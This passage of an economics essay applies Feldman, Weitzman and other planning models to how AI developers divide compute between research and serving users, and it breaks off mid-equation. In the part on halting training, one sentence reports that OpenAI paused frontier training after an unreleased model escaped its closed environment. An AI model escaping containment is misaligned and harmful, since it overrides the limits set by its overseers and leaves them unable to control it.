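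The only evidence of DeepMind's research share is indirect. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion of central expenses in 2025, mostly for shared AI research. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around a million H100s for research. That would be over 60 per cent of its estimated total, but the total is uncertain enough that the share could be 40 per cent or nearly 100 per cent.

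The research share also depends on what counts as serving. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI's figures probably leave out. At the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate, these chips would add 25 per cent to OpenAI's compute, and counting them all as serving would lower its research share in 2025 from about 49 per cent to 39. But OpenAI cannot move those chips to research, so leaving them out makes sense if the question is how a developer chooses to divide its compute.

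Most of the research share goes to something other than training the models that people use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of the final training runs for released models with total spending on research compute. These runs took 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, tests of new methods and models that the companies never released. (The figures measure money. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of the actual calculations is somewhat smaller.)

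Final training runs and experiments both belong in K1 by Feldman's rule, since both expand what the developer can do later. A final training run uses known methods to produce a model that can serve users, much as a construction firm uses steel to build a mill. Experiments are closer to making machine tools, because they improve the methods for every later model. A developer could therefore keep its research share constant and still slow its long-run progress by moving compute from experiments to final runs.

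### The share of added compute

All these figures describe a developer's total stock of compute or its total yearly bill, whereas λ is a share of new capacity. As with Feldman's two sectors, λ equals the research share u only in balanced growth. If λ is lower than u, u falls towards λ.

OpenAI's yearly spending on compute rose by $9.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. Spending on research compute rose by about $3 billion, so research got roughly a third of the increase, although it still made up half of the 2025 total.

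Measuring chips instead of money gives a higher figure. If total compute grows by a factor G while the research share goes from u0 to u1, then

λ = (Gu1 − u0)/(G − 1)

as long as the developer retires no chips. OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1,743,000 H100s during 2025, a factor of about 4.5. With research shares of 74 and 49 per cent, λ comes to 0.42. This calculation applies each year's average share to the chips in use at the end of that year, so it is only approximate. Either way, OpenAI was ploughing back less than its research share suggests.

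OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If research again got a third of the increase, its share of compute spending would fall to about 38 per cent, even though the amount spent on it would more than double.

A new AI developer has research but no users, so its research share starts near 1 and falls to any lower target, whereas a poor country has to build up to its target. OpenAI gave research at least a third of the capacity it added, so its research share fell more slowly than it would have if all the new capacity had gone to users.

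OpenAI's split of compute also changed faster than the split of capital does in the model. In the worked example with capital of 100, planners who set λ at 0.6 raise the capital-goods sector's share of capital from 10 to only 11.5 per cent in the first year, because new machines are a small part of the total. The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell by about 25 percentage points in a year. Nearly four fifths of the compute it had at the end of 2025 had arrived during that year, and its research compute still roughly tripled, so it could have made the whole change without moving any existing chips from research to serving.

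## Whether capacity can be switched between consumers and investment

A developer may be able to change its research share even faster by reassigning chips already running. Feldman's planners could not do this with machines, since a loom cannot build a rolling mill. Capital is shiftable if its owner can switch it between making investment goods and making consumer goods after installing it.

Real economies have both shiftable and non-shiftable capital. Weitzman pointed out that machine tools are almost useless for baking bread, but a railway can carry building materials as easily as flour. A steam turbine runs the same way whether its electricity powers a metal-cutting machine or a sewing machine. In a 1971 article, he asked when Feldman's model is still a good guide for a country where some capital is shiftable.

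### Weitzman's third sector

Weitzman kept an investment sector (construction, cement, machine tools) and a consumption sector (flour, bread, clothing), and added a third for everything that supplies both, including freight transport, fuel, chemicals and electricity.

New machines stay in whichever sector receives them, but planners can redirect electricity and freight at any time. If they divert a clothing factory's power to a machine-tool plant, they in effect move part of a power station from Feldman's consumer-goods sector to his capital-goods sector.

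Freeing shared input leaves the clothing factory idle. How much consumption the country loses depends on a_C, the amount of shared input that each unit of consumer goods needs. In Weitzman's units, a_C is also the fraction of the capital behind consumer goods that lies in the shared sector. If a town's cloth is made using looms worth 50 roubles and power stations and railways worth 50 roubles, a_C is 0.5. Freeing one rouble's worth of shared input then reduces cloth output by two roubles' worth, because the looms stop too. In general, each unit of shared input freed reduces consumption by 1/a_C units.

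Suppose that all capital is in use at the start and that the saving rate is below the planner's target, s*. Let U'(C0) be the value the planner places on one more unit of consumption at that point, and q0 the value of one more unit of investment. Weitzman's theorem is that the planner should leave the shared inputs where they are, and follow Feldman's path exactly, if and only if

U'(C0)/a_C ≥ q0

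The left side is what consumers lose when a unit of shared input goes to investment, and the right side is what the country gains. A country that starts far below its target has a high q0, so its planner is more willing to idle factories.

The same condition can be written as a threshold. The country follows Feldman's path if its initial saving rate is at least s', where

s'/(1 − s') = a_C^(β/(β − ρ)) × s*/(1 − s*)

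When a_C is 0, s' is 0 and Feldman's path is always best. As a_C approaches 1, s' approaches s*, and a country that starts even slightly below its target would shift capital.

Weitzman tried some rough numbers with logarithmic utility, which makes η equal to 1 and the exponent 1/s*. With a target of 0.3 and a_C at 0.5, s' is about 0.04, so a country that starts with a saving rate of 0.05 follows Feldman's path. If a_C is 0.9 instead, s' is about 0.23, and the same country would idle consumer-goods factories to speed up investment.

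He thought a_C was probably low enough in a poor country, where people mostly consume food, clothing and housing. He wrote that even with investment as the top priority, the Soviet Union might have been foolish to take vehicles away from consumer goods just to avoid investing in transport. He concluded that Feldman's story "probably makes a good parable", though it was not literally true.

These numbers support him less than they seem to. The country in his example would start shifting capital if a_C were 0.54 instead of 0.5. And with an η of 1, a target of 0.3 implies a discount rate of 0.7β. If β is 0.3, that is 21 per cent a year, which is very impatient for a planner who wants to transform the economy. A planner with a discount rate of 3 per cent and an η of 3 has the same target but much higher thresholds:

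| a_C | s' if η = 1 and ρ = 0.21 | s' if η = 3 and ρ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

With the more patient planner, a country that starts at 0.05 follows Feldman's path only if a_C is below about 0.15. The parable therefore works better for patient planners than for hurried ones like Stalin's.

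### What consumers lose when capital can move

In the running example, the planner with an η of 2 at first values a new machine at about six times the equivalent cloth, so this planner will redirect shared inputs if a_C is more than about one sixth.

Suppose half of the capital behind each kind of output is shared. The planner puts every new machine into the investment sector and redirects power and freight as fast as those machines can use them. Investment grows at 0.6 a year instead of 0.3, and consumption falls from 27 to 21.6 in 1.7 years. The planner then adds to the shared capital as well, which gets the idle consumer factories running again and returns consumption to 27 by year 3.3. Consumption stays there until year 5.9, when the saving rate reaches its target and balanced growth begins.

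The table compares this with a country that shifts no capital and with one that can shift all of it. All three have the same planner and starting point.

| Capital that can serve either use | Lowest consumption | Consumption rises above 27 for good | Consumption in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | after 6.7 years | 42.4 |
| Half | 21.6 | after 5.9 years | 46.9 |
| All | 16.5 | after 3.6 years | 63.6 |

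If capital can be shifted freely between sectors, consumers see gains sooner and consume more after ten years, but their consumption first falls by 39 per cent. In Feldman's model capital cannot be shifted, so the planner cannot impose that initial cut.

### Developers that have moved chips

An AI developer's chips, data centres and power supply can serve users or research, so a_C is close to 1. Research also needs little equipment of its own, so nothing slows the switch between them as a shortage of machine tools would. The developer is therefore in nearly the same position as the country in the last row of the table, and can adopt whatever research share it wants almost at once.

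OpenAI moved chips from research in March 2025, when a new image generator attracted far more users than the company had capacity for. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes a company video in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present". A planner with non-shiftable capital could not have moved capacity this way.

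The move went from investment to consumption, the opposite of the case that Weitzman considered historically relevant. His theorem has a counterpart for an economy that invests more than it wants to. There, the deciding factor is the fraction of the capital used to make investment goods that is shared. For a developer this fraction is also close to 1, so a young company with more research compute than it wants can switch the surplus to consumers immediately.

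DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, moves capacity in both directions every day. According to its own description, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, all the machines in its inference system serve users during the busy daytime hours, and some switch to research and training at night, when demand is low. It serves its models on Nvidia H800 chips, using number formats that match those used in training.

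Switching chips away from users at night affects them very little, since few are awake. It is good evidence that the hardware can do both jobs, but weaker evidence that a developer would take chips from paying customers who want them. The closest case to that is OpenAI's decision in early 2026 to shut down its video generator, Sora. In an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that the company could not sustain two separate lines of models while compute was limited, and had to put its main effort into developing the GPT series.

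Weitzman found that, in an economy with several consumer goods, the pressure to shift capacity away is greatest for the goods from which the most shared input can be recovered. Video generation uses a lot of compute, so it was a likely candidate for such a shift. But Brockman also said that OpenAI would not have enough compute even for its two most important products. Some of the compute Sora had used may therefore have gone to users of other products instead of to research.

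Developers can also stop a training programme at short notice. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment, and had shifted resources towards safety. This did not necessarily change the research share, because safety experiments are also research.

The next month OpenAI ran short of capacity for users again. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company launched a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026 and stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan a week later. If chips can be moved in days, it is unclear why OpenAI turned these customers away. It may have valued the research more than their subscriptions. Or it may already have moved all the chips it could, since its head of product said the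 company was "pulling all the levers possible". Under either explanation, OpenAI does not always move chips to whoever will pay for them today.

### What keeps compute in place

Some hardware is much better at training models than at serving users, or the reverse. 3DTested's *OpenAI couldnt finance its data centers* describes an OpenAI contract, running until 2028, for 750 megawatts of chips from Cerebras, a maker of very large processors. The chips are for low-latency inference, which means answering users with as little delay as possible. The same article says that other chips have great difficulty displacing Nvidia's in large-scale training. AI Productivity, a technology site, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company is developing its own inference-only chips.

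Inference-only chips restrict a developer differently from how looms restrict Weitzman's planner. The planner's factories need both looms and electricity, so diverting the electricity idles the looms. Inference-only chips and general-purpose chips can each serve users alone. A developer with 40 inference-only chips and 60 general-purpose ones can therefore move any of the 60 to research, and users lose only the work those chips were doing. The inference-only chips limit the share of compute that can go to research, but they don't increase the service users lose for each chip moved.

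OpenAI's orders suggest where that ceiling might be. Osmonbekov lists plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 of AMD processors and 10 of custom chips made with Broadcom, with the new capacity starting to arrive in the second half of 2026. If the custom chips could only run inference, they and the Cerebras chips would make up about 40 per cent of the planned additions. Research could still take the other 60 per cent, more than the roughly half it got in 2025.

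The ceiling may be higher in practice, because inference-only chips can run AI systems for research as well as for users. The more research AI systems do, the more research these chips can support.

Weitzman's version of the problem returns when power is scarce. In *What if we run out of capacity*, Tunguz quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saying in October 2025 that he might have chips in inventory but no "warm shells" (buildings that already have power) to plug them into. A developer in that position could power more training chips only by switching off some inference chips, which would then stand idle like the looms.

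Networking makes it easier to move chips from research to serving than to move them back. A large training run needs fast connections between all its chips, while each copy of a model that serves users runs on a small group. A developer can divide a training cluster into hundreds of small groups that each serve users, but cannot easily combine small groups in different cities into one cluster for a large run. The small groups are still useful for smaller experiments, and final training runs are a minority of research spending.

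Different makes of chip cause a similar problem. Amazon's Trainium chips can both train and serve models, but engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it will run on them. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips. That was roughly two fifths of Anthropic's compute.

A developer's contracts fix how much compute it has more firmly than how it uses that compute. OpenAI owes rent on its chips whether it uses them to answer questions or to run experiments. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that compute requires commitments "made years in advance", but that OpenAI's contracts allow some flexibility between suppliers and types of hardware (quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'*).

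The exception is compute that a cloud company uses to sell the developer's models to its own customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI estimates that these sales used roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for these chips but may not have enough control over them to switch them to research.

Promises to customers also make it harder to move compute to research. Business Today's *OpenAI pauses $200 Pro subscriptions* reports that when the company ran short of compute in September 2026, its head of product said the priority would always be good service for existing users. By May of that year, OpenAI had also started offering businesses "Guaranteed Capacity", according to a summary by a news aggregator, NBot's *What compute and energy challenges is OpenAI currently facing?* (2026). Such a guarantee protects customers the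 way rigid capital protected consumers in Feldman's model. Users without one have only the developer's word that it will not move the chips serving them to research.

Like the networking problem, these promises mainly make it harder to move compute from serving to research. A developer that gives too much compute to research can correct the mistake in days, as OpenAI did in March 2025, but one that has sold too much guaranteed service has to wait for contracts to end or new chips to arrive.

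A company that has bought too many inference-only chips may not have to wait long to correct the balance. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If 40 per cent of a fleet is inference-only and the fleet triples in a year by adding only general-purpose chips, the inference-only share falls to 13 per cent. Osmonbekov notes that AI chips can lose much of their value in a few years, far sooner than Soviet factories retired their machines. If the supply of chips or power grew more slowly, the same purchasing mistake would last for most of the hardware's life.

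A research share chosen today therefore constrains a developer much less than λ constrained a planner, because the developer can revise it next month, whereas λ determined what a country's plant could make decades later. The closer equivalent of λ is the choice of what to order and where to build. That choice determines, for example, how much of the new hardware can only do inference and whether a site has enough power and fast enough connections for a large training run. OpenAI's planned additions are about fourteen times its 2025 capacity, so most of the decisions that could constrain it concern chips it has not yet installed.

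## When serving consumers pays for the investment

In Feldman's closed economy, textile mills contribute nothing to investment. But an AI developer buys its chips with money from customers and investors, so serving users can add to its investment as well as take resources from it. Some economists in the 1950s and 1960s argued that consumer goods also contributed to investment in poor countries.

### Food and clothing as an input

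C. N. Vakil and P. R. Brahmananda, two economists in Bombay, attacked India's Second Five-Year Plan in *Planning for an Expanding Economy* (1956). Millions of Indians worked on farms but added almost nothing to the harvest, and planners hoped to employ many of them on investment projects. Vakil and Brahmananda objected, as Domar later did, that these workers would need food, clothing and other basic goods, which the two economists called wage goods, before a new steelworks made anything. Moving people off the farms doesn't free all the food they used to eat, because the relatives who stay behind eat more. The supply of wage goods therefore limits how many people a country can employ in building, so Vakil and Brahmananda wanted investment to go to producing wage goods first.

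We can add this argument to the two-sector model. Suppose that the workers who make one unit of capital goods consume ω units of consumer goods. Everyone else then has C − ωI. Each year consumption rises by (1 − λ)β2I, while the needs of the workers making capital goods rise by ωλβ1I. Everyone else gains only if

ω < (1 − λ)β2/(λβ1)

In the worked example with λ = 0.6, the limit on ω is two thirds. At that limit, the machine-builders take all the additional cloth and everyone else's consumption stays at 25 forever. Under full ploughback, the planner with an η of 2 holds total consumption at 27 for 6.7 years, but by the end the machine-builders need almost 15 of it, which halves what is left for everyone else.

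India's planners had a good reply because their plan was much milder. With a ploughback share of one third and productivities of 0.20 and 0.65, the limit on ω is 6.5. In Mahalanobis's table, each new worker in the capital-goods sector adds about 4,100 rupees of income a year. To reach the limit, that worker would have to consume about 27,000 rupees' worth of goods a year. Mahalanobis also expected farms and household workshops to supply most of the extra consumer goods with little capital.

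But this reply depends on his estimates of how much those farms and workshops would produce, and India soon had to import more food than planned. The equations also leave out construction time, during which builders are already spending their wages. Vakil and Brahmananda expected the plan to cause inflation for this kind of reason.

### Where the saving comes from

The government's panel of senior economists had already endorsed Mahalanobis's approach by twenty to one. The dissenter, B. R. Shenoy, argued in 1955 that the plan called for investing more than Indians were willing to save, and that creating money to fill the gap would raise prices.

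His objection exposes a gap in the model, which assumes that people consume whatever the mills make. In a country where people spend their wages as they like, they may try to buy more cloth than the mills produce. Prices then rise until their wages buy only the cloth that exists. Inflation thus forces them to save, and the burden falls mostly on people whose wages don't keep up with prices.

The planners could reply that the state would raise saving through taxes and the profits of public enterprises, and that it needed only about 13 per cent of each increase in income. They could add that in a closed economy, saving achieves nothing without plants that make machines. Investment is limited by both saving and the capacity to make machines, and a country can invest only as much as the lower limit allows. Each side was right about one of these limits. But the government had not fully solved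 the saving problem, since the plan it adopted relied on deficit financing for 1,200 of its 4,800 crores of public spending.

As with wage goods, the criticism is much stronger against bolder plans. When productivity is the same in both sectors, a ploughback share of 0.6 requires people to save 60 per cent of every increase in income. A government can raise that money through taxes, but a company has to persuade someone to provide it.

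### Machines bought with exports

K. N. Raj and Amartya Sen dropped the assumption of a closed economy in *Alternative Patterns of Growth under Conditions of Stagnant Export Earnings* (1961). The country in their model earns a fixed amount of foreign currency each year and has to choose which machines to buy with it.

If the country spends an amount E on looms every year, consumption rises by β2E a year. If it instead spends E a year on machines that make looms, it gets more looms each year than the year before, so consumption rises slowly at first and then faster. Without depreciation, consumption under the second plan overtakes consumption under the first after 2/β1 years, or 6.7 years when β1 is 0.3. The country can also buy machines that make more machines of their own kind, which again produces Feldman's compound growth.

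Trade therefore didn't remove the case for heavy industry as long as exports were stagnant. India's planners thought they were, because world demand for tea, jute and cotton cloth was growing slowly. Critics, including the economist Manmohan Singh in a 1964 book, thought India could do much more to increase its exports.

If exports can grow, the argument for giving priority to machine-building becomes much weaker, because a mill can export its cloth and use the earnings to import machines. If each unit of capital in the mill earns x a year and a unit of imported machinery costs p, the mill has an effective β1 of x/p. The planner should then build whichever kind of plant provides more machines per unit of capital.

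### The revenue equation

An AI developer is close to this last case, since it sells services and buys chips. Let X be its compute and u its research share, so that (1 − u)X serves users. Each unit of serving compute brings in rA a year after running costs, where A is capability and r is the revenue per unit of useful work. A unit of new compute costs c, and a fraction δ of the existing stock wears out each year. If the developer spends all its revenue on compute, its compute grows at the rate

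g = rA(1 − u)/c − δ

With rA/c = 1 and δ = 0.2, a developer with a research share of 0.2 grows at 60 per cent a year. Raising the share to 0.6 cuts growth to 20 per cent. With capability fixed and no outside money, putting more compute into research therefore slows growth, whereas a higher ploughback share speeds it up in Feldman's model.

The table compares two developers that each start with 100 units of compute.

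| Year | Total compute, u = 0.2 | Total compute, u = 0.6 | Research compute, u = 0.2 | Research compute, u = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 182 | 122 | 36 | 73 |
| 2 | 332 | 149 | 66 | 90 |
| 3 | 605 | 182 | 121 | 109 |
| 5 | 2,009 | 272 | 402 | 163 |

The developer that gives research the smaller share has more research compute after 2.7 years and has used more in total after 4.3 years. A developer that wants as much research compute as possible in five years should therefore begin by serving users.

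The equation has the same form as Feldman's formula for balanced growth, in which growth equals β1 times the capital-goods sector's share of capital. Here, serving compute takes the place of the capital-goods sector because it earns the money for new chips. Research takes the place of consumption, since it uses chips without bringing in more.

That undervalues research, which is meant to raise A. In this example, the developer with u = 0.6 would need twice the other developer's capability to grow as fast.

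The equation also assumes that the developer can buy any number of chips at the same price and sell everything the chips produce. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that the price of renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months in early 2026. If the purchase price rose by the same proportion, the two growth rates would fall from 60 and 20 per cent to 34 and 7 per cent. One developer can outbid the others for chips, but if all developers expand together, they mostly push up c until fabs can make more chips.

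### What customers have paid for

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they pay a yearly rent instead of c. Their revenue covers the rent only if the research share is at most 1 minus the rent on a unit of serving compute divided by the revenue from that unit.

We can compare this limit with OpenAI's and Anthropic's actual figures. OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked documents described by the technology site TechSpot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.6 billion in 2025, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts it at $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in that quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing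 by 4x per year*.

| Developer and period | Revenue per dollar of serving compute | Highest research share that revenue could cover | Actual research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $2.1 | 51% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1.6 | 36% | 49% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $1.7 | 41% | 60% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | about $7 | about 85% | about 75% |

The last row is the least certain. Its research share comes from *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, an article on the Swedish site Dagens PS, which cites the *Financial Times* for the claim that only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers. The limits also count only compute costs, and Anthropic's other costs were almost as large in the first half of 2026.

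In 2024 and 2025, both companies did more research than their customers paid for. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue. Its revenue covered 38 per cent of its costs, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

The revenue equation gives a rough idea of how fast OpenAI could have grown without investors. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so OpenAI's average 2025 capacity of about 1.25 gigawatts would cost around $47 billion to build. Its revenue was 28 per cent of that. If a fifth of the equipment wore out each year, revenue could have paid for growth of 7 or 8 per cent, before staff and electricity costs, whereas capacity actually tripled.

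Anthropic moved close to paying its own way in 2026. Its compute bill fell from 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent a year later, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. (It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but most of that was an accounting charge that grew with the company's own valuation.)

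Moving about 1 per cent of Anthropic's compute from research to customers would have covered the third-quarter loss, if the additional service had earned as much as existing service. Customers had wanted more service earlier in the year, when the company was limiting their use at peak hours. Anthropic seems to have valued the research more than the extra revenue.

### How outside money loosens the constraint

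If investors provide new money each year equal to a fraction f of the cost of the developer's compute, growth becomes

g = rA(1 − u)/c + f − δ

With an f of 0.4, the developer with a research share of 0.6 also grows at 60 per cent a year. It now has as much compute as its rival and three times as much research compute. Outside money lets a developer raise u without slowing its growth, as long as the money keeps coming.

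Suppose all this money is debt at 8.5 per cent interest, and the developer borrows to pay the interest too. While growth continues at 60 per cent, the debt settles at about 78 per cent of the cost of the developer's compute. If the lenders then refuse to lend more and want repayment over five years, growth drops from 60 per cent to about minus 2 per cent. The debt looked manageable because of the developer's rapid growth, which itself depended on borrowing.

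Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied how Anthropic obtained this kind of finance. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in infrastructure. A company created for one of the deals is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips. It leases the chips to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders.

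Broadcom, a supplier that benefits from sales of these chips, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the $30 billion pays 5.75 per cent interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5 per cent, partly because its lenders are also repaid last. In separate deals, lenders provided $15.2 billion for data centres, and Google partly guaranteed the rent. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

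By October 2026 lenders were increasingly fearful and exasperated, according to Hoffman's *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reported that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. The company still raised a record $81.3 billion in November by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

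The developer raised another $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which design, make or rent out AI chips. A supplier that invests in a customer can expect some of the money back as orders, so its investment is weaker evidence that an outsider would consider the developer a good risk.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before these sales, and commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Those funds could cover the $69.8 billion due within a year, but customers or new investors will have to provide most of the rest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that it needs annual revenue of $1 trillion within a few years to stay ahead of its spending, according to The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question hanging over AI*.

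Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It had therefore spent little of its investors' money. Much of the outside finance it relied on had gone to companies that bought chips and rented them out.

### What the spending implies about expected profits

Five of these companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) account for most spending on AI infrastructure. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put their combined capital spending at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and expect about $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. They use these figures to work out what the companies must believe about future profits.

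A value-maximising company adds capital until it expects the last unit to earn just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. With unchanged technology, each further unit earns less than the one before, so a company that plans to have much more capital must expect that capital to become more productive. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the capital stock a company wants rises in proportion to productivity, and the planned investment implies that productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. Once the capital is in place, output and the earnings of capital also rise by that factor.

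This is an estimate of what managers expect, and they may be wrong. It also assumes that each company invests to maximise its value and can easily raise the money. In these figures, a company that overbuilds for fear of falling behind would look like one that expects large profits. The assumption about raising money is becoming harder to defend, since Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital than their operations bring in.

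### When investors are too optimistic

Investment can have lasting effects even if the beliefs behind it are false. In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), AI capital does tasks that workers used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. They save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer, which lowers the long-run interest rate and makes a large capital stock worth keeping. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital, but if it starts at the low level and investors judge returns correctly, it stays there.

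A period of excessive optimism can move the economy from the low level of capital to the high one. Investors overestimate the return on AI capital, share prices rise, and companies invest more. As the returns disappoint, investors revise their beliefs and prices fall. If companies have built enough capital by then, the economy continues to the high level and stays there. Otherwise, it falls back to the low level.

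In Caballero's model, the optimistic investors consume less during the boom to fund it, as Feldman's planner forced consumers to do. They then lose money when prices fall, while workers end up with higher wages. Ending the investment early also does more damage than in Feldman's model. If Feldman's planners stop building steelworks after three years, the country keeps the ones it has and consumption grows more slowly than planned, whereas in Caballero's model capital shrinks back towards its old level.

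Chips are a difficult case for this theory because they lose value quickly. Faster depreciation raises what each unit of capital must earn before anyone will replace it, which makes the high level harder to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a large data centre. Still, chips can remain useful even if the company that ordered them can't pay for them. If Anthropic defaulted on its chips, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale, and another developer could use them.

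### A planner and rival firms

Feldman's planner can make people wait for cloth because they have nowhere else to buy it, but an AI developer's users can switch to a rival. If the developer held service constant for years and gave all its new compute to research, it would lose most of the new customers, and the revenue from them, to competitors.

Competition also makes it costly to do less research. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion a year, and each wins a share of it equal to its share of their combined research spending. Each does best by spending $25 billion, which leaves it a profit of $25 billion. If one of them halves its research alone, its market share falls to a third and its profit to $20.8 billion. If both halve it, they keep equal shares and each makes $37.5 billion. Neither will cut first, although both would gain from an agreement. (This example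 leaves out what users gain from better models, so it doesn't show that the extra research is wasted.)

Anthropic's position fits this pattern. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot automate AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they allocate compute, and says the company would expect its own figures to change if developers coordinated on slowing down. The share of compute Anthropic devotes to research therefore depends partly on what its rivals do, whereas Feldman's planner could choose λ based only on the country's own needs.

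A developer also has to book capacity before it knows how much customers will use. Amodei has warned that Anthropic could overstretch its finances by buying too much.

Investors can also change their minds long before the chips pay for themselves. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had won investors over by spending less freely. Soviet households could not withdraw their share of the investment if they thought the planners were building too many steelworks. But India's planners were buying machines abroad, and they depended on foreign creditors when their reserves ran low in 1958. A developer that relies on outside money depends on investors in a similar way every time it needs to raise more.

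## When investment yields ideas rather than machines

Like Feldman's machines, each chip can do only one job at a time, but a better algorithm can be used on every chip at once. Economists call such goods non-rival, because using them in one place leaves just as much for use elsewhere.

*GATE* includes this difference in its equations. Better software increases the useful work done by all existing compute, while better hardware improves only the chips bought afterwards. If software efficiency doubles, a fleet of 100 chips immediately does the work of 200. If new chips become twice as fast instead, and the developer replaces 30 per cent of its fleet in a year (about the rate at which chips lose value in *GATE*), the fleet does the work of 130 by the end of the year.

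### A deeper sacrifice and an earlier return

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, X, and gives a fraction u of it to research. Its users receive

services = A(1 − u)X

where A is capability, as before. Suppose also that research raises A at a constant rate:

growth rate of A = θuX

Here θ measures how productive research compute is. To match the earlier example of machines, let θX be 0.3 and compare research shares of 0.2 and 0.6. Capability then grows at 6 and 18 per cent a year respectively. The table sets the total work done by the compute at 100 in year 0.

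| Year | Services with u = 0.2 | Services with u = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 108 | 98 |
| 10 | 146 | 242 |
| 15 | 197 | 595 |
| 20 | 266 | 1,464 |

The second developer's users start with half as much service as the first's, but overtake them after about 5.8 years. In the machine model, consumption starts level, falls at most 4 per cent behind and pulls ahead after 9.7 years. The developer's users lose far more at first because the developer takes working chips away from them, whereas Feldman's planners leave the existing mills alone. The users recover sooner because each improvement helps every serving chip at once.

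The total service since the start draws level after 9.7 years. This matches the machine model because total service here follows the same equation as consumption in Feldman's model. A mill keeps working after it is built, so consumption in that model is a running total of past investment in mills.

This is the one-sector Harrod–Domar model in different notation. Capability replaces capital, the research share u replaces the saving rate, and θX replaces β, so a higher research share speeds up growth immediately.

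The equation also makes growth depend on how much compute the developer has, not just on how that compute is divided. A developer with twice the chips improves twice as fast, whereas in Feldman's model a country with twice the capital grows no faster than another with the same proportions. OpenAI's research compute roughly tripled in 2025, so by this equation its rate of progress should have tripled too.

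*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the historical pace of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady, although by its figures research staff and experimental compute have each been growing about threefold a year. If developers need ever more research to keep up the same pace, the assumption of constant returns is wrong.

### When ideas get harder to find

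A more general equation lets the returns vary. Writing Ȧ for the yearly increase in A,

Ȧ = θA^φ(AuX)^σ

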